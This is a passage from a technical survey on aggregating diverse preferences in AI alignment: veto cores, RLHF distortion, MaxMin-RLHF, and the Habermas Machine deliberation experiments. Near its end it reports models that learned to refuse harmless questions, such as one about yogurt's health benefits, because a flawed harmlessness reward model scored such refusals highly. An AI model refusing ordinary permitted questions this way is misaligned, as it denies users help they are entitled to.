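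Unlike maximin, which selects R, the core protects large groups as well as small ones. It also uses only rankings, so it doesn't require comparing one person's score with another's, but it can't distinguish a serious objection from a trivial one. B and C could block P just as easily if they liked all three answers and liked P only slightly less than the other two.

### Voting by veto

A simple procedure always finds an option in the core, which proves that the core is never empty. Dennis Mueller introduced it in 1978 to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list, so there is one more option than there are voters. The voters then take turns to strike out the remaining option they like least. Ianovski and Kondratev give a case with four voters and five options:

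| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Still available | Strikes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a | a, b, c, d, e | a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a | b, c, d, e | d |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a | b, c, e | c |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b | b, e | b |

Option e survives, and no coalition can block it. Suppose k voters all prefer every option in some set S to e. Each of them struck out an option while e was still available, so each struck out something they liked less than e. None of those k options can be in S, and neither can e. There are n + 1 options in total, so S has at most n − k members. Their share of the options, (n − k)/(n + 1), is never more than 1 − k/n, so the coalition cannot block e.

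When the numbers of voters and options don't match, the same idea works with divisible vetoes. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) calls one version SimultaneousVeto. Every option starts with as many points as there are voters, and all voters remove points from their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. In the example, P, Q and R start with 100 points each. The 55 members of A remove points from R while the other 45 users remove points from P. R runs out first, when P has about 18 points left. The members of A then start removing points from Q, but P runs out before Q has lost a quarter of its points, so Q wins.

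Moulin also showed that if coalitions had more power than this, every answer could be blocked. For example, three equal groups might each have a different last choice among three answers. If exactly a third of the voters were enough to block one answer, the groups would block all three.

Later work applies the principle to other kinds of result. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends it to slates of several winners, and Micha and Kizilkaya extend it to complete rankings. In a ranking, a coalition can object to an option being ranked too high, or to several options it dislikes appearing together near the top.

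### Choosing from unlimited statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so nobody can list them all and count the share that a coalition prefers. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. They assume a fixed source of statements, such as a model with a particular prompt, and write μ(S) for the probability that the source produces a statement in S. A coalition of k voters then *ε-blocks* a statement x if all its members prefer everything in S to x and

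μ(S) > 1 − k/n + ε.

The ε-core contains the statements that no coalition ε-blocks. A larger ε makes blocking harder. To block a statement x, a coalition of 45 percent must prefer more than 55 percent of the source's output to x when ε = 0, and more than 65 percent when ε = 0.1. Some slack is necessary because the exact core can be empty when there are infinitely many statements, for instance if everyone agrees that each statement is worse than the next.

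The *critical ε* of a statement is the smallest ε at which it belongs to the ε-core, so lower values mean better common ground. In the example, with equal weights, it is 0 for Q, 0.12 for P and 0.22 for R. By this measure R, the maximin answer, is further from common ground than P, the majority's favourite, because a larger group can object to R.

A developer can learn about the statements and the voters through two kinds of query. A *generative query* draws a statement from the source. A *discriminative query* asks a voter either for their least favourite statement in a set or for their preference between two statements. The algorithm is voting by veto on a sample:

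1. Draw a number of statements from the source.
2. Pick a voter at random and strike out the remaining statement that this voter likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

With enough draws, the surviving statement is very probably in the ε-core. The number of draws needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population or the variety of possible statements. For 95 percent certainty, the formula gives about 10,800 statements and the same number of vetoes when ε = 0.1, and about 1.5 million of each when ε = 0.01.

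No algorithm can do substantially better in every case. Chooi and colleagues prove this using a source that produces only two statements, each preferred by half of the voters. The statement in the ε-core depends on which one the source produces slightly more often. Finding it is therefore like detecting a bias of size ε in a coin, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. They use a similar argument for the vetoes, with two populations that are almost evenly divided.

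The ε-core always accounts for at least a share ε of the source's output, so at ε = 0.1 about 30 draws will include a member of it with 95 percent probability. Identifying which of those 30 statements belongs to the core is much harder.

### A test on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on preferences that the language model GPT-5 mini generated while playing 100 personas. For each of six political topics, the model wrote one statement as each persona and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured the winner's critical ε against the full set, where 0.01 corresponds to one voter or one statement in a hundred. They also asked a GPT model to write its own compromise, giving it varying amounts of information.

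| Method | Critical ε, abortion | Average over six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption (simultaneous vetoes) | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |
| GPT, shown the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 |
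| GPT, shown statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 |
| GPT, shown descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.0056 |

The veto rule came closest to the core, as expected, and Borda, the rule that idealised RLHF follows, came second. Schulze's average distance from the core was about ten times the veto rule's, but still equivalent to less than one voter in a hundred. So although Schulze can override 45 percent of users, it rarely overrode a minority anywhere near that large here. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. On data from real elections, with full information, Borda again did best among the standard rules and plurality did worst.

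The four GPT methods look good on abortion but less good on the other topics. Schulze did better than all four on four of the six topics. On trust in institutions, all four GPT methods did worse than a randomly chosen statement.

The models did badly when the voters were unusual. When only conservative personas voted on abortion, the critical ε was 0.28 for the model told only the topic and 0.11 for the one that saw descriptions of the voters, compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for the veto rule. Chooi and colleagues had expected poor results here because developers train these models to suit the general population. A model's judgment of what makes a fair compromise may therefore be reliable only for typical audiences. However, GPT-5 mini simulated the voters' rankings, and real conservatives may rank the statements differently.

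### Who supplies the statements

The core measures a coalition's claim by the share of the source's output that the coalition prefers, so whoever chooses the source strongly influences the result. In the example, Q stays in the core only while the source produces answers like P at most 45 percent of the time and answers like R at most 85 percent of the time. If a developer switches to a model that produces answers like P half the time, A can block both Q and R, and P becomes the only answer in the core, even though no user's preferences have changed.

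Chooi and colleagues see this dependence partly as an advantage. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and an insult to a minority 1 percent of the time. The core lets even a small minority block the insult, because nearly everything else the model produces is better. Schulze's result doesn't depend on how many near-identical neutral summaries there are, so a slight majority that preferred the insult could make it win. But the core's dependence on the model can also hurt a minority. If the model rarely writes the kind of answer that religious traditionalists prefer, they will seldom have enough better statements to block anything.

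Chooi and colleagues say the source must itself be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model (one without the later training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour), a model specially trained for the purpose, or, as in their experiment, statements written from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. Weighting all conceivable statements equally would not work, because the few that people care about could then have a combined weight of zero.

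Drawing statements from random voters can return power to the majority, even though it sounds like the fairest method. If each of the 100 users contributed their favourite of the three answers, P would make up 55 percent of the pool. A prefers P to both alternatives and needs only 45 percent of the pool to block them, so it would block both. Chooi and colleagues prove more generally that if a source produces statements in proportion to their total utility, and a clear majority's first choice has more than half of that utility, then only that statement is in the core. Proportional vetoes protect a minority from a united majority only if the majority doesn't also supply most of the statements.

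### Rules between majority power and minority power

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, adjust these weights deliberately, using a family of rules with one parameter, k. Each voter gives a point to each of their k favourite options and then casts k vetoes. Each veto removes a point from the voter's least favourite remaining option. If that option has no points, it is eliminated and the veto moves on to the voter's next least favourite.

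At k = 1, an option's strength depends only on its first-choice votes, the weighting that made P win earlier. When k equals the number of options, all options start with equal strength and the winner comes from the proportional veto core. In the example, k = 2 and k = 3 both select Q. In general, a group that agrees on which options are worst can exclude one of them if it has more than 1/k of the voters, which means a majority at k = 2 and just over a tenth at k = 10.

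The extra protection for minorities weakens the guarantee for voters as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points on a map, where distance stands for disagreement, and compare the voters' total distance from the winner with the lowest total that any option could achieve. In the worst case this ratio is 3 at k = 1, which is the best that any rule without randomness can guarantee from rankings. It rises by 2 each time k increases by 1, and for ten options it reaches 19. Yet giving minorities more blocking power doesn't improve the guarantee for the most distant voter, which is that the winner is at most three times as far away as necessary, whatever the value of k. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy open.

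The k = 1 rule can declare a tie between two options even if every voter prefers the same one, because an option that is nobody's first choice has no weight and can't help block a worse one. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every option. The worst-case ratio stays at 3 if the added weight is small enough for the number of voters.

### Which answers a society could consent to

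A ranking doesn't show which options a person finds acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore ask people both to rank the options and to say which ones they accept. The result, which they call *collective consent*, is a set of permitted options that can be any size. They give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a decisively better option exists.

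The ordinary core can fail the first test. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which nearly everyone accepts nearly every option, yet the only option in the core is one that nobody accepts. Their first change to the core is to stop people from helping to block an option they find acceptable. Even then, an option with almost no support may remain in the core because its opponents don't agree on enough better ones.

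Doubling everyone's blocking power ensures that a majority accepts every permitted option, but it also doubles the power of tiny groups. Dong and colleagues prefer an *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares a coalition's size with the number of people who accept the option instead of the whole population. A minority of s people out of n can then always exclude a share s/(n − s) of the options. Ten percent of the people can exclude 11 percent of the options, 30 percent can exclude 43 percent, and half can exclude everything they jointly reject. To handle decisively better options, a final step keeps only the options that everyone accepts, if there are any.

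Applying this procedure to the 100 users changes the result. If an answer is acceptable at 0.4 or above, R is acceptable to everyone, so only R remains, which is the same result as maximin. At a threshold of 0.2, Q and R both remain. Information about acceptability can reverse a result based on rankings, but the new result depends on the threshold people use for acceptability.

Dong and colleagues compared such rules on five datasets: ratings of AI responses to ethical prompts, surveys from political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and synthetic preferences. In CoVal, the AI dataset, annotators ranked four responses and could flag any as unacceptable. A rule that permitted every response a majority accepted violated minority protection in 50 of the 319 cases. A rule related to the mean objective, which permitted responses whose average rating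 exceeded the average threshold of acceptability, violated it in 12. For kidney transplants, the two rules violated it in 37 and 27 of 60 cases. The version of the core that only stops people from blocking what they accept had no such violations, but in 52 of the CoVal cases it permitted a response that fewer than half of the annotators accepted. The approval-weighted core avoided both problems on all five datasets.

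### How far preference training can miss the best average

A developer who would give up minority protection for higher average utility can't rely on standard preference training to maximise that average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the shortfall by *distortion*, which is the best average utility a model could achieve divided by the average the training method delivers, in the worst case over all populations.

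They assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward gap replaced by s times the difference between that user's own utilities for the two answers. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and s measures how reliably choices follow them. If users pick an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 percent of cases, s is about 4.6.

This randomness makes choices partly reflect how much people care. If the 100 users chose this way, Q would win about 54 percent of its comparisons with P, even though 55 users prefer P, because A's members care less about the difference than B's do.

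The information is incomplete, because the formula flattens out for strong preferences. At s = 4.6, a user with a utility difference of 1 chooses the better answer 99 percent of the time, and a user with a difference of 0.1 does so 61 percent of the time. The first preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the choice only about four times as far from an even split. Suppose that 19 percent of users give one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while 81 percent give that answer 0 and all the others 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost even. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but nobody can tell from the data which answer is the minority's favourite.

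For this reason, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s),

which is 2.34 at s = 4.6. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise comparisons.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. Its distortion is at most the square of that bound, about 5.5 at s = 4.6, if there is no limit on how far training can move the model. Under the usual limit on the model's drift, the worst case grows exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues show how with an example of three answers. A large majority loves c, slightly likes a and sees no value in b, while a tiny minority values only b. Raters mostly compare a and b with c, and the minority's strong preference makes b win slightly more of those comparisons than a. If the model almost never wrote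 c before training, and the limit on drift prevents it from starting to, training pushes it towards b.

RLHF can therefore err by overriding a minority with strong preferences or by favoring a tiny minority, so it doesn't implement majority rule, the mean objective, or minority protection. But the exponential result holds only when raters compare answers drawn from a very different mix than the model's own output. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match.

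*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to groups. If a system knows which groups its users belong to and can answer them differently, one training method can meet the same bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This helps with personalisation but not with a default that must be the same for everyone.

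### Worst cases and typical cases

A worst-case theorem covers every possible pattern of preferences, including patterns that no population has. It shows how badly a rule can do, but not how often that happens. The formula for sampling statements requires thousands of draws because it has to cover near-ties, but in the simulations 20 statements and 20 voters were enough to get very close to the core. Similarly, the distortion of 1.28 for coffee is well below the distortions in the constructed examples, though it may not carry over to issues like abortion, where people disagree more bitterly.

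Membership in the core can also mean little in ordinary cases. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when there are many voters, few options and every ranking is equally likely, the core contains half of the options on average. It then excludes only options that an unusually large number of voters rank last. Random rankings have no cohesive minorities, which are the groups the core protects. The core may exclude much more where opinions cluster, as they do on polarising topics.

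We therefore need data on real disagreements to know how often the choice of rule matters. CoVal offers a first indication. In 175 of its 319 cases, at least one of the four AI responses was not flagged as unacceptable by any annotator, though flagging was optional, so the lack of a flag is weaker evidence than explicit approval. In the other 144, every response was flagged by at least one annotator, and a rule has to determine whose objection prevails.

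## Experiments in training models for the worst-off group

Voting rules choose among finished answers, but a developer who wants a chatbot to protect its least satisfied users has to build that aim into training, where nobody has a complete list of answers or of users' preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first full method for this. The method fits a separate reward model to each group of raters, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

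### Why one reward model leans towards the majority

Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to one group and 20 percent to another. For one pair of answers, majority raters choose the first answer 90 percent of the time and minority raters choose it 20 percent of the time. In the pooled data, the first answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 percent of the time, and a single reward model will predict that figure. It is 14 points from the majority's true rate and 56 points from the minority's. With two groups, the error for each equals the gap between their rates multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

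Chakraborty and colleagues derive a lower bound on what this costs a group. They compare the model that ordinary RLHF produces with the one it would produce if only that group had done the rating, and score both with the group's own reward. The gap is at least

K × ε(1 − η)/λ²,

where η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and K collects the remaining constants. Smaller and more distinctive groups lose more. The proof squares an earlier bound but drops the squares on ε and 1 − η. Restoring them weakens the bound, since neither quantity exceeds 1, but the direction stays the same.

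The impossibility result of Chakraborty and colleagues rules out less than its name suggests. It compares a shared model with a model built for one group alone, and no shared model can match that standard for every group when groups want different things, even if developers train it by maximin. In the idealised case, a developer could also reach the maximin solution by training on a single weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the right weights, so the number of reward models is not the real obstacle. Ordinary RLHF in effect weights groups by how many ratings they supply.

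### Sorting raters and raising the lowest reward

Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from the ratings:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.
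4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The language model's training then maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − λ·KL(π‖π₀).

Here E[r_u(x, y)] is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to the answers y over all prompts x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀. Each round of training finds the group that currently has the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

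Here maximin compares the groups' average rewards over all prompts, whereas in the example of the 100 users it compared their scores for a single answer. A religious minority that likes a chatbot's cooking advice could therefore have a high average reward even if it found every answer about religion offensive.

The method also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards, which the ratings do not provide. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would fit the ratings equally well. But that group might then never count as the worst off. A developer has to choose a zero point by convention, for instance by setting every group's average reward for the starting model's answers to zero. Training would then maximise the smallest gain any group makes over the starting model, regardless of which group was worst off at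 the start.

### Results with simulated groups

The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used automated ratings rather than human ones. In a small test, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80 percent of the ratings and preferred positive reviews, as judged by an automatic classifier, while a simulated minority supplied the rest and preferred short reviews. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because a single review can satisfy both preferences.

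The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 acted as the raters, following instructions such as to prefer answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, accuracy for the minority was 49 percent, about the same as guessing, and at ten to one it was 42 percent.

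Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, with the majority's figure first.

| Majority and minority preference | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
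| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At a ratio of ten to one, the two win rates in each row total about 100, so the majority's gain matched the minority's loss. Under MaxMin-RLHF they total between 110 and 118, so judges with opposite instructions both tended to prefer its answers to the original model's. The majority gave up little, since its best result under any single reward model, at any ratio, was only about a point higher than under MaxMin-RLHF.

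However, the ten-to-one model is a weak baseline. MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from 30 simulated users of each kind, so the fair comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Balancing the raters raises the minority's average win rate from 45 to 53 percent, and MaxMin-RLHF adds another 4 points, so most of the demonstrated benefit could come from rebalancing the data. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If we pool the three rows and treat the comparisons as independent, MaxMin-RLHF's 12-point advantage over ten-to-one training is about twice its standard error, but its 4-point advantage over balanced training is less than one standard error.

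### A test of the welfare functions on real people

Bakker and colleagues tested different welfare functions in the project that led to the Habermas Machine. Groups of four or five UK participants wrote opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement, and a reward model used each member's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft. A welfare function combined these predictions to select a statement, which the participants rated from 1 to 7.

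The main system picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Its statements received both a higher average rating and a higher minimum rating from the group than unselected drafts did. In about half of the rounds, group members began on different sides of the question. In 41 percent of those rounds, everyone at least mildly agreed with one or more of the system's statements.

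In a further experiment, the researchers used the same drafting model but chose among its 16 drafts in three ways: by the average, the product and the lowest of the predicted scores. They then applied the same three functions to the ratings that participants actually gave. Each function was meant to pick the statement that scored best on its own measure, but none did. Only one of the nine comparisons differed reliably from chance, and it was the opposite of what was intended, since the statements picked by the average had higher lowest ratings than those picked by the minimum. If the comparisons were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

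### Why the functions made no difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three functions have similar results because selecting by the average already helps the strongest dissenter. This is likely in small groups, because each person in a group of five contributes a fifth of the average. If people's scores were independent and normally distributed, the correlation between a draft's average and its lowest score would be about 0.67 in a group of five but only 0.23 in a group of 100. The null result is therefore weak evidence about a default answer for millions of users, where a dissatisfied 1 percent hardly affects the average.

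The drafts may also have been too similar. The same model wrote all 16 from the same opinions, presented in different orders. Selecting the best of 16 by the average beat a single unselected draft in roughly 59 percent of comparisons. If selection helps that little, changing the selection rule probably helps even less.

The questions were also fairly mild. The researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discrimination, and about half of the rest did not divide the group. Filtering the questions was a reasonable precaution, but it excluded many of the disputes in which a minority has the most at stake.

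Noise in the ratings would hide small differences, especially in the minimum, which depends on one person's response. Participants rated every statement twice, and 31 percent of the people in the evaluations were too inconsistent to meet the researchers' standard of reliability.

The reward model may have been too weak to identify the dissenter. It was trained only on pairs of statements that a person had rated more than one point apart, so it had no examples of the small differences that probably separated the drafts. It also learned only which of two statements the same person would prefer, so, as in MaxMin-RLHF, its training didn't determine how high one person's scores should be relative to another's. If one person's scores are all too high or too low, every draft's total shifts by the same amount, so the draft with the highest average stays the same. But the draft with the highest minimum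 can change, because the lowest score may belong to someone whose predicted scores are all too low rather than to the person who really objects. This could explain why selecting by the average did better even when judged by the minimum.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. If participants rated all 16 drafts, researchers could see whether the best draft really differed between functions. If it did, the problem would be in the predictions of people's ratings, and otherwise in the drafts or the groups.

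### Choosing each word for the least satisfied person

One response to similar drafts is to optimize for the worst-off person while the model is writing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses a language model prompted with a person's opinion to stand in for that person. It treats the model's probability for each next token (a word or part of a word) as a measure of how well the token fits the person's view. A statement's score for that person is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the search seeks the statement whose lowest score across people is highest.

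Choosing the best next token each time could produce vague text, because noncommittal words often offend nobody. Blair and Larson therefore tried a method that looks four tokens ahead, which can keep a controversial opening if a later qualification makes it agreeable. They also tried beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step.

They tested these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data and scored each statement by its *perplexity* for the least satisfied person's stand-in. A perplexity of 3 means that the text was as hard for the stand-in to predict, on average, as a choice among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87 and the look-ahead method 4.18, compared with 6.35 for the best of four complete drafts and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same model.

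These figures show that the search succeeds by its own measure, but not that people would prefer the results. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the statements, simulated the people and measured success. The evidence from real people comes from a separate check on 42 participants who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The simulated people's scores correlated only weakly with these ratings, although the correlation was stronger when the model was given more of a participant's opinion.

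Blair and Larson also consider choosing the statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximise the product of people's expected utilities. A coalition can block a choice if it could make all its members better off using only its proportional share of the probability, such as a third of the probability for a third of the people. No coalition can block this lottery. In a toy example with 81 possible statements and artificial voters, the statement with the highest total utility became easy to block as preferences polarised. Calculating the lottery exactly requires listing every possible statement, so it is practical only for very short texts or a restricted set of phrases.

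### Collecting more ratings from poorly represented people

A developer can also intervene earlier, by deciding whose opinions to collect. Human ratings are expensive, so developers sometimes let an AI model guess what a person would prefer, but its guesses are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a limited number of human ratings where they would most improve the welfare of the people represented. They measure welfare by how accurately the training data record a person's preferences, not by whether that person likes the model's answers.

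Each person i has a utility U_i, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for that person. Asking the person about a comparison removes its error. The value of asking is approximately

(s/M) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ−1),

where s is the estimated error on that comparison, M is the number of comparisons per person and w_i is a weight set by the developer. The parameter ρ corresponds to 1 − α in the isoelastic family, so ρ = 1 gives the average and lower values favour badly represented people. The method repeatedly picks the most valuable question, which Ding and colleagues prove is the best use of the budget if the error estimates are right.

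Most of the tests used personas with synthetic preferences, although one dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to real opinion surveys. In one collection of personas, labels guessed by the AI gave an average utility of 81.9 percent overall and 77.1 percent for the worst-represented tenth. Replacing a random fifth of the labels with true ones raised these figures to 85.5 and 81.8 percent. Choosing that fifth by the new method at ρ = 1, which maximises the average, raised them to 90.4 and 87.5 percent, so even this setting substantially helped the worst-represented tenth.

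Changing the welfare function had much less effect. Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. At ρ = −5, the formula gives someone with a utility of 0.77 only about 25 percent more weight than someone with a utility of 0.82, so most questions are still decided in favor of the same people. Explicitly doubling the weight of a designated tenth at ρ = 1 raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points but lowered both the average utility and the utility of the worst-represented tenth.

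The differences between welfare settings almost disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues trained models under four settings on two collections, and no measure of how well the models predicted preferences varied by more than 0.13 points across settings. Choosing questions with the new method instead of at random produced a gain of at least 0.37 points, so better information mattered more than the welfare function, as in the experiment with UK participants. Thirteen people also ranked the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them. They ranked the new method above random selection, but they were judging what would suit a fictional persona, not what they themselves found acceptable.

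### Training against the hardest preferences

The worst-off "group" can also be a combination of priorities. Some users might want a chatbot to be mostly helpful, others mostly harmless or funny. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model that takes these priorities in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods trained on priorities drawn from a fixed distribution. Their method instead uses an adversary, a procedure that keeps shifting the distribution towards the priorities that currently receive the lowest reward.

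They justify this with a lemma about averages. Suppose a share ε of preferences is hard to serve. A robust model earns reward u on the easy preferences and v on the hard ones, where v is no higher than u. A rival model earns u + Δ on the easy ones and v − Δ on the hard ones. The rival's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, but its minimum is lower by Δ. If 5 percent of preferences are hard, u = 0.7, v = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, the rival averages 0.775 against the robust model's 0.685, but earns 0.3 instead of 0.4 on the hard preferences. The rival has the higher average whenever fewer than half of the preferences are hard. The lemma shows how averaging treats small shares of preferences, but not that this treatment is wrong, which is the moral question that divided Rawls and Harsanyi.

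The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, and reward models, not people, scored the outputs. No fixed distribution worked well everywhere. Concentrating on balanced priorities was the best of three fixed choices when harmlessness competed with helpfulness, but the worst when humour competed with helpfulness. Adversarial training matched or beat all three in both cases. On one dataset, BeaverTails, it also achieved the highest reward for the worst-served priorities. Adversarial training took about 9 hours of GPU time, compared with 102 for training eleven separate models.

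This helps with personalisation more than with a shared default, because each user gets an answer that fits their own priorities. The adversary looks for low reward rather than high regret, so it may concentrate on priorities that no model could serve well. Its search must also be good enough to find the real worst case. An and Du describe a similar problem with neural networks that design auctions. If the search for a bidder's most profitable lie is weak, the auction seems to reward honesty during training, but a stronger search later finds profitable lies.

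Errors in a reward model carry over to the models trained on it. In one dataset, the harmlessness reward model gave high scores for refusing questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Whichever training method was used, models trained on it learned to refuse when the prompt emphasised harmlessness. A different reward model, held out of training, penalised the same refusals.

### Estimating who is worst off

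All these methods depend on knowing who is dissatisfied, which is harder with real people than with simulated ones. MaxMin-RLHF sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but each rater followed one of two opposite instructions. Real people may agree with one group about abortion and another about taxes. If a developer allows for two groups when there are three, the method may merge the smallest into a larger one, whose average will then hide the smallest group's low scores.

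Sorting raters into groups is especially unreliable when each person gives few ratings. Suppose 90 percent of raters belong to a majority that picks the first of two answers 70 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent pick it 30 percent of the time. With five comparisons per person, sorting would misplace 16 percent of each group even if these rates were known exactly. Out of every 100 raters, the group labeled as the minority would then contain about 15 people from the majority and only 8 from the real minority. With fifteen comparisons per person, it would contain about 5 from the majority and 9 or 10 from the real minority.

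Even when group membership is known, the group with the lowest estimated approval tends to be the one with the noisiest estimate. Suppose ten groups all have a true average approval of 0.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. With nine raters per group, the lowest of the ten estimated averages will typically be about 0.35, and training will focus on a group that is no worse off than the others. With 900 raters per group, the lowest estimate will be about 0.485. Konya and colleagues ran into this problem with small subgroups of real participants.

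A developer can reduce such false alarms by merging small groups, moving uncertain estimates towards the overall average, or replacing the minimum with a welfare function that also counts the other groups' scores. Each remedy makes it easier to miss a small group that really is dissatisfied. Collecting more ratings from small groups avoids that trade-off, but halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many ratings.

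## Experiments with AI-written group statements

A model that infers who is dissatisfied from a few ratings will make mistakes, but people can correct some of them if they see a draft before it is final. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement on behalf of a small group, collects the members' criticisms and revises the text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024).

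### One round of deliberation

In most of the experiments, about five people considered a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without meeting or exchanging messages. A round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
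4. The Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and selected one draft. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and the Schulze method selected the winner.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winner.
7. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants ranked those too.
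8. The participants chose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The same voting rule is applied first to predicted preferences and then to real ones. Participants never see the drafts that lose the simulated election, so a bad prediction can remove the draft a minority would have liked best.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, further trained on data from 2,473 earlier participants. The researchers collected all their data in 2023, so the results come from a system several generations behind current ones.

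### Comparison with human mediators

In one experiment, one randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the AI statements, even after the researchers controlled for those statements' greater length. However, the mediators were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first drafts because nobody wrote critiques for the mediators to use.

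A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than statements by amateur mediators. Its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the Habermas Machine represents minorities better than an amateur mediator does.

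In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements from that version higher, so the critiques improved the text.

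### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers also asked participants for their positions before and after each session. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed with a position. In a group of five, the gap is 20 points when the group splits three to two and 60 points when it splits four to one, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

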